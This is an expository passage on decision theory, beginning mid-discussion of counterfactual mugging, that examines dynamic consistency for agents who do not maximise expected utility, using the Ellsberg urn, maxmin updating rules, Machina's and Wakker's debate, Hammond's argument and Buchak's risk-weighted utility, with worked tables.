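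A defender of paying could say that learning the result has changed the agent for the better, because she knows more, but also for the worse, because she has stopped caring about the heads branch. By Spohn's rule, she should then judge as someone who has the new information and still cares about both branches. This doesn't yet give her a reason to pay. Someone who knows that the coin landed tails gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 adds nothing to her expected utility, however much she cares about it. To reach 4,950, she would have to treat the 0.5 as a measure of how much the heads branch matters to her rather than how likely it is.

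## Agents who do not maximise expected utility

An ordinary bet, unlike the choice in counterfactual mugging, changes nothing in the branches the agent has ruled out. Even so, new information can reverse her ranking of two bets if she does not value them by expected utility.

### The Ellsberg urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow. The number of black balls, *b*, is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 60. Someone will draw one ball at random, and an agent may bet on its colour. Winning has a utility of 90 and losing has a utility of 0, so the expected utility of a bet equals the number of balls that would win it.

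| Bet | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | *b* | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 90 − *b* | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. No single estimate of *b* fits both preferences, since the first requires an estimate below 30 and the second requires one above 30. But an agent has both preferences if she judges each bet by the lowest expected utility it has for any possible *b*. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*, and they call her uncertainty about the proportion *ambiguity*.

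Now suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, her choice makes no difference, because the two bets in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, she faces the same choice in both pairs, between a bet that pays 90 if the ball is red and one that pays 90 if it is black. A single preference between those two bets can't agree with both of her earlier rankings.

If she conditions on "not yellow" for every possible *b*, the probability of red is 30/(30 + *b*), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The worst case is now 30 for red and 0 for black. She therefore bets on red in both pairs, although she had planned to bet on black in the second.

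The earlier proof that conditioning leaves the best plan unchanged still works for any one value of *b*. Splitting the second pair into branches shows that the proof fails for the worst case.

| Bet | Contribution if not yellow | Contribution if yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 30 | 60 − *b* | 90 − *b* |
| Black or yellow | *b* | 60 − *b* | 60 |

If she bets on black or yellow, each black ball missing from the urn means one more yellow ball, which also wins. The worst case for the total is therefore 60, even though the worst case for each branch taken separately is 0. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the yellow balls no longer make up for a shortage of black ones.

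Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, counts choices over time among the main challenges for theories that depart from expected utility. The agent can abandon her plan, keep taking the yellow branch into account, change how she updates, or change her original ranking of the bets.

### Abandoning the plan

If she conditions on every *b* and chooses afresh, she gives up dynamic consistency. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) accepts this inconsistency for its own updating rule, and notes that experimenters often observe it. But it isn't good policy just because people behave this way.

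Suppose she holds a ticket for red or yellow, and a trader offers to swap it for a ticket for black or yellow, charging a fee of 10. Her worst case rises from 30 to 50, so she accepts. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, he offers to swap black for red, charging another 10. Her worst case, leaving aside the fee she has already paid, rises from 0 to 20, so she accepts again.

| Ball | Keeps her first ticket | Makes both swaps |
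|---|---|---|
| Red | 90 | 70 |
| Black | 0 | −20 |
| Yellow | 90 | 80 |

She ends up worse off whatever colour the ball is. A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second swap and refuse the first, which leaves her with a worst case of 30. A resolute chooser would make the first swap and refuse the second, which gives her 50.

Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, describes a politician who exploits this kind of inconsistency. A voter chooses between the status quo and a new policy, and there are two equally likely states. Suppose, for example, that the new policy is 2 better than the status quo in one state and 1 worse in the other, so it is better by 0.5 on average. The politician, who wants to keep the status quo, arranges for the voter to receive one of two messages that reveal the state, but doesn't say which message goes with which state. After either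 message, the voter thinks it may have revealed the state in which the new policy is worse, so he chooses the status quo, as he could have predicted before receiving any message.

With an experiment of known reliability, the politician could get the voter to choose the status quo at most three quarters of the time. Cheng proves that the politician gains nothing from ambiguous messages if she also judges by the worst case and the voter sticks to his best plan.

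### Letting excluded outcomes matter

The agent can instead keep her plan by continuing to take into account what a yellow ball would have paid. After learning "not yellow" in the second pair, she still evaluates the bet on black as part of a bet on black or yellow, worth 60, and the bet on red as part of a bet on red or yellow, worth 30, so she bets on black. In the first pair, a yellow ball would have paid nothing, so she bets on red.

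Machina (1989) defends this approach in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, he holds that an agent's later preferences should take account of the risks she has already borne. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat to give to either Abigail or Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss, arguing that their mother prefers tossing to choosing. She refuses, and it seems reasonable for her to consider that he has already had his chance.

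In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) replies that the mother refuses because of fairness and an earlier commitment. We therefore can't infer from her refusal how a person's attitude to risk should affect their later choices. He also argues that if outcomes in excluded branches matter, so do the decisions the agent would have made there.

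In his example, an event has a probability of one half. If it occurs, the agent chooses between X (an even chance of $112 or nothing), Y (an even chance of $100 or nothing) and Z ($40 for certain). If it doesn't occur, she chooses between A (an even chance of $100 or nothing) and B ($40 for certain). She values plans by a rule that gives extra weight to gains that are certain.

| | With A | With B |
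|---|---|---|
| X | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z | 23.9 | 25.7 |

Her best plan is X with A. Suppose the event occurs and we want to know how she now ranks Y and Z. The usual method holds A fixed, because it belongs to her best plan, and so ranks Y above Z, 24.2 to 23.9. But if X had never been available, her best plan would have been Z with B, and she would have chosen Z over Y. The usual method makes her ranking of Y and Z depend on whether she could have had X.

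Wakker recommends pairing each option with whichever of A and B suits it better, which gives Z a value of 25.7 and Y a value of 24.2. The resulting ranking doesn't depend on X, but Z's value depends partly on a choice the agent would have made in a situation she knows didn't arise. Wakker grants that a reader may find such "vacuous promises" irrelevant, but thinks this reader should object to resolute choice itself and not to his method. If X becomes unavailable without warning, however, it is reasonable to hold A fixed, because A really was the agent's plan for the other branch.

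The Ellsberg agent avoids this difficulty because she has nothing to decide if the ball is yellow. But someone who followed Machina's approach throughout her life would have to keep track of the outcomes and choices in every branch she has left behind. Machina suggests that she may ignore distant branches once their influence has faded.

### Updating to protect the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the worst-case rule after the update but apply it to fewer possibilities. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, she discards the values of *b* that would make her planned bet look too poor. The table shows the largest range of *b* she can keep in each pair.

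| Pair | Planned bet on "not yellow" | Values of *b* she keeps | Worst case for red | Worst case for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or black | Red | 0 to 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Red or yellow, or black or yellow | Black | 30 to 60 | 30 | 45 |

She now follows her plan in both pairs. Setting *b* = 30 each time would also leave her willing to make either bet, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that using a single value of *b* for both pairs doesn't always work. They add an option that pays 50 on red or black, and the same as the other bets if the ball is yellow. Her best plans don't change, but to carry them out she must now value her planned bet at 50 or more after the update. She therefore has to assume at most 24 black balls in the first pair and at least 38 in the second.

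Her beliefs after the same report about the same urn therefore depend on which bets she was offered. This is hard to accept if her set of values for *b* is supposed to represent her evidence, because she learns nothing about the urn from the bets, but easier if the set only describes her choices.

The method also guarantees less than conditioning does under expected utility. It ensures only that the plan she chose remains at least as good as the alternatives that agree with it outside the branch she is in. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule for updating worst-case preferences can always preserve the whole earlier ranking of such alternatives. Their later paper *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the method to other theories of ambiguity, including some based on regret.

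### Changing the earlier ranking

The agent could also bring her earlier ranking into line with her later one. Bastianello and colleagues describe a way to do this using a panel of experts with different opinions about the urn. They add experts who each combine one existing member's probability for yellow with another's probabilities for red and black if the ball isn't yellow. Economists call the enlarged set of opinions *rectangular*.

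One expert thinks there are no yellow balls, and another thinks there are no black ones. Combining their beliefs in one way gives a new expert who thinks all 90 balls are red. Combining them in another way gives one who thinks there are 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow.

| Bet | Worst case, original panel | Worst case, enlarged panel |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 10 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 0 |
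| Red or yellow | 30 | 30 |

The agent now prefers red or yellow to black or yellow from the start, so she has no plan to abandon if the report is "not yellow". But she also prefers red to black or yellow, although everyone on the original panel knew that 30 balls would win the first bet and 60 would win the second. Bastianello and his co-authors accept this as a result of the extra ambiguity that the coming report creates. That seems a lot to accept for the sake of consistency, since the report doesn't change how many balls of any colour are in the urn.

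Some drawback of this kind is difficult to avoid. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that worst-case preferences can't be dynamically consistent without restrictions on what the agent might learn and on the set of probabilities. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a similar condition, which fewer cases satisfy than one might expect, for a less extreme rule, the *smooth ambiguity* model, if the agent is to be dynamically consistent and also ignore outcomes that have been ruled out.

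Finally, she could go back to expected utility and adopt a single probability for each colour. If she expects 20 black balls, she prefers red to black, by 30 balls to 20, and red or yellow to black or yellow, by 70 to 60. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she still prefers red. But she has to give up Ellsberg's pair of preferences, which many people consider reasonable.

Peter Hammond gave a general argument for expected utility in 1988. He considered agents who treat any later part of a decision problem the same way whether they face it alone or within a larger one. If they do this across a sufficiently wide range of problems, and their preferences have no sudden jumps, they must choose as if they maximised expected utility. The urn shows why this requirement is so strong, since the two pairs are identical after "not yellow" and such an agent must therefore make the same bet in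 both.

Machina's agent doesn't meet Hammond's requirement, and neither does an agent who updates as Hanany and Klibanoff propose. Hammond's theorem therefore shows what these agents have to give up, but not that they will lose money. If a resolute chooser foresees every offer and never picks a plan that is worse than another in every state, she can't end up worse off in every state than if she had refused all offers, because refusing them all was one of her available plans. She has no such guarantee against offers she didn't foresee.

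### Rejecting free information

In the second Ellsberg pair, the agent would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. Without the report, she bets on black or yellow, which has a worst case of 60. If she hears the report and chooses afresh, she ends up with red or yellow, which has a worst case of 30. She would therefore pay up to 30 beforehand to avoid the report. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her because it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

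Something similar can happen when all the probabilities are known. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Someone who avoids risk might square these probabilities, so that an even chance of utility 100 or 0 is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her.

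Suppose the asset owner values plans in this way, the buyer offers 50, and the report is as reliable as before. If she reads the report and keeps the asset only when the news is good, she has a 0.9 chance of getting at least 50 and a 0.4 chance of getting 100. This plan is worth 0.81 × 50 + 0.16 × 50 = 48.5 to her.

| Plan | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sell without reading | 50 | 50 |
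| Hold without reading | 25 | 50 |
| Read, and hold only on good news | 48.5 | 65 |

She would be better off selling without reading. But if she reads a favourable report, she will be 80% confident that the asset is good and will value holding at 0.64 × 100 = 64, so she won't sell. If she foresees this, she will refuse to read the report even though it is free. She is worried about the 0.1 chance that a favourable report will persuade her to keep a worthless asset. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) describes these as cases where the gains from accurate evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

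*Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if the kind of risk-avoidance Buchak defends is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs.

The owner would have no practical reason to refuse the report if she could commit herself to selling regardless of what it says. That plan is worth 50, the same as selling without reading. She can ignore what she reads, so any plan she could carry out without the report is still available with it. Accepting free information therefore never leaves a resolute chooser worse off by her own earlier standard, provided that the value of each plan doesn't depend on which other plans are available.
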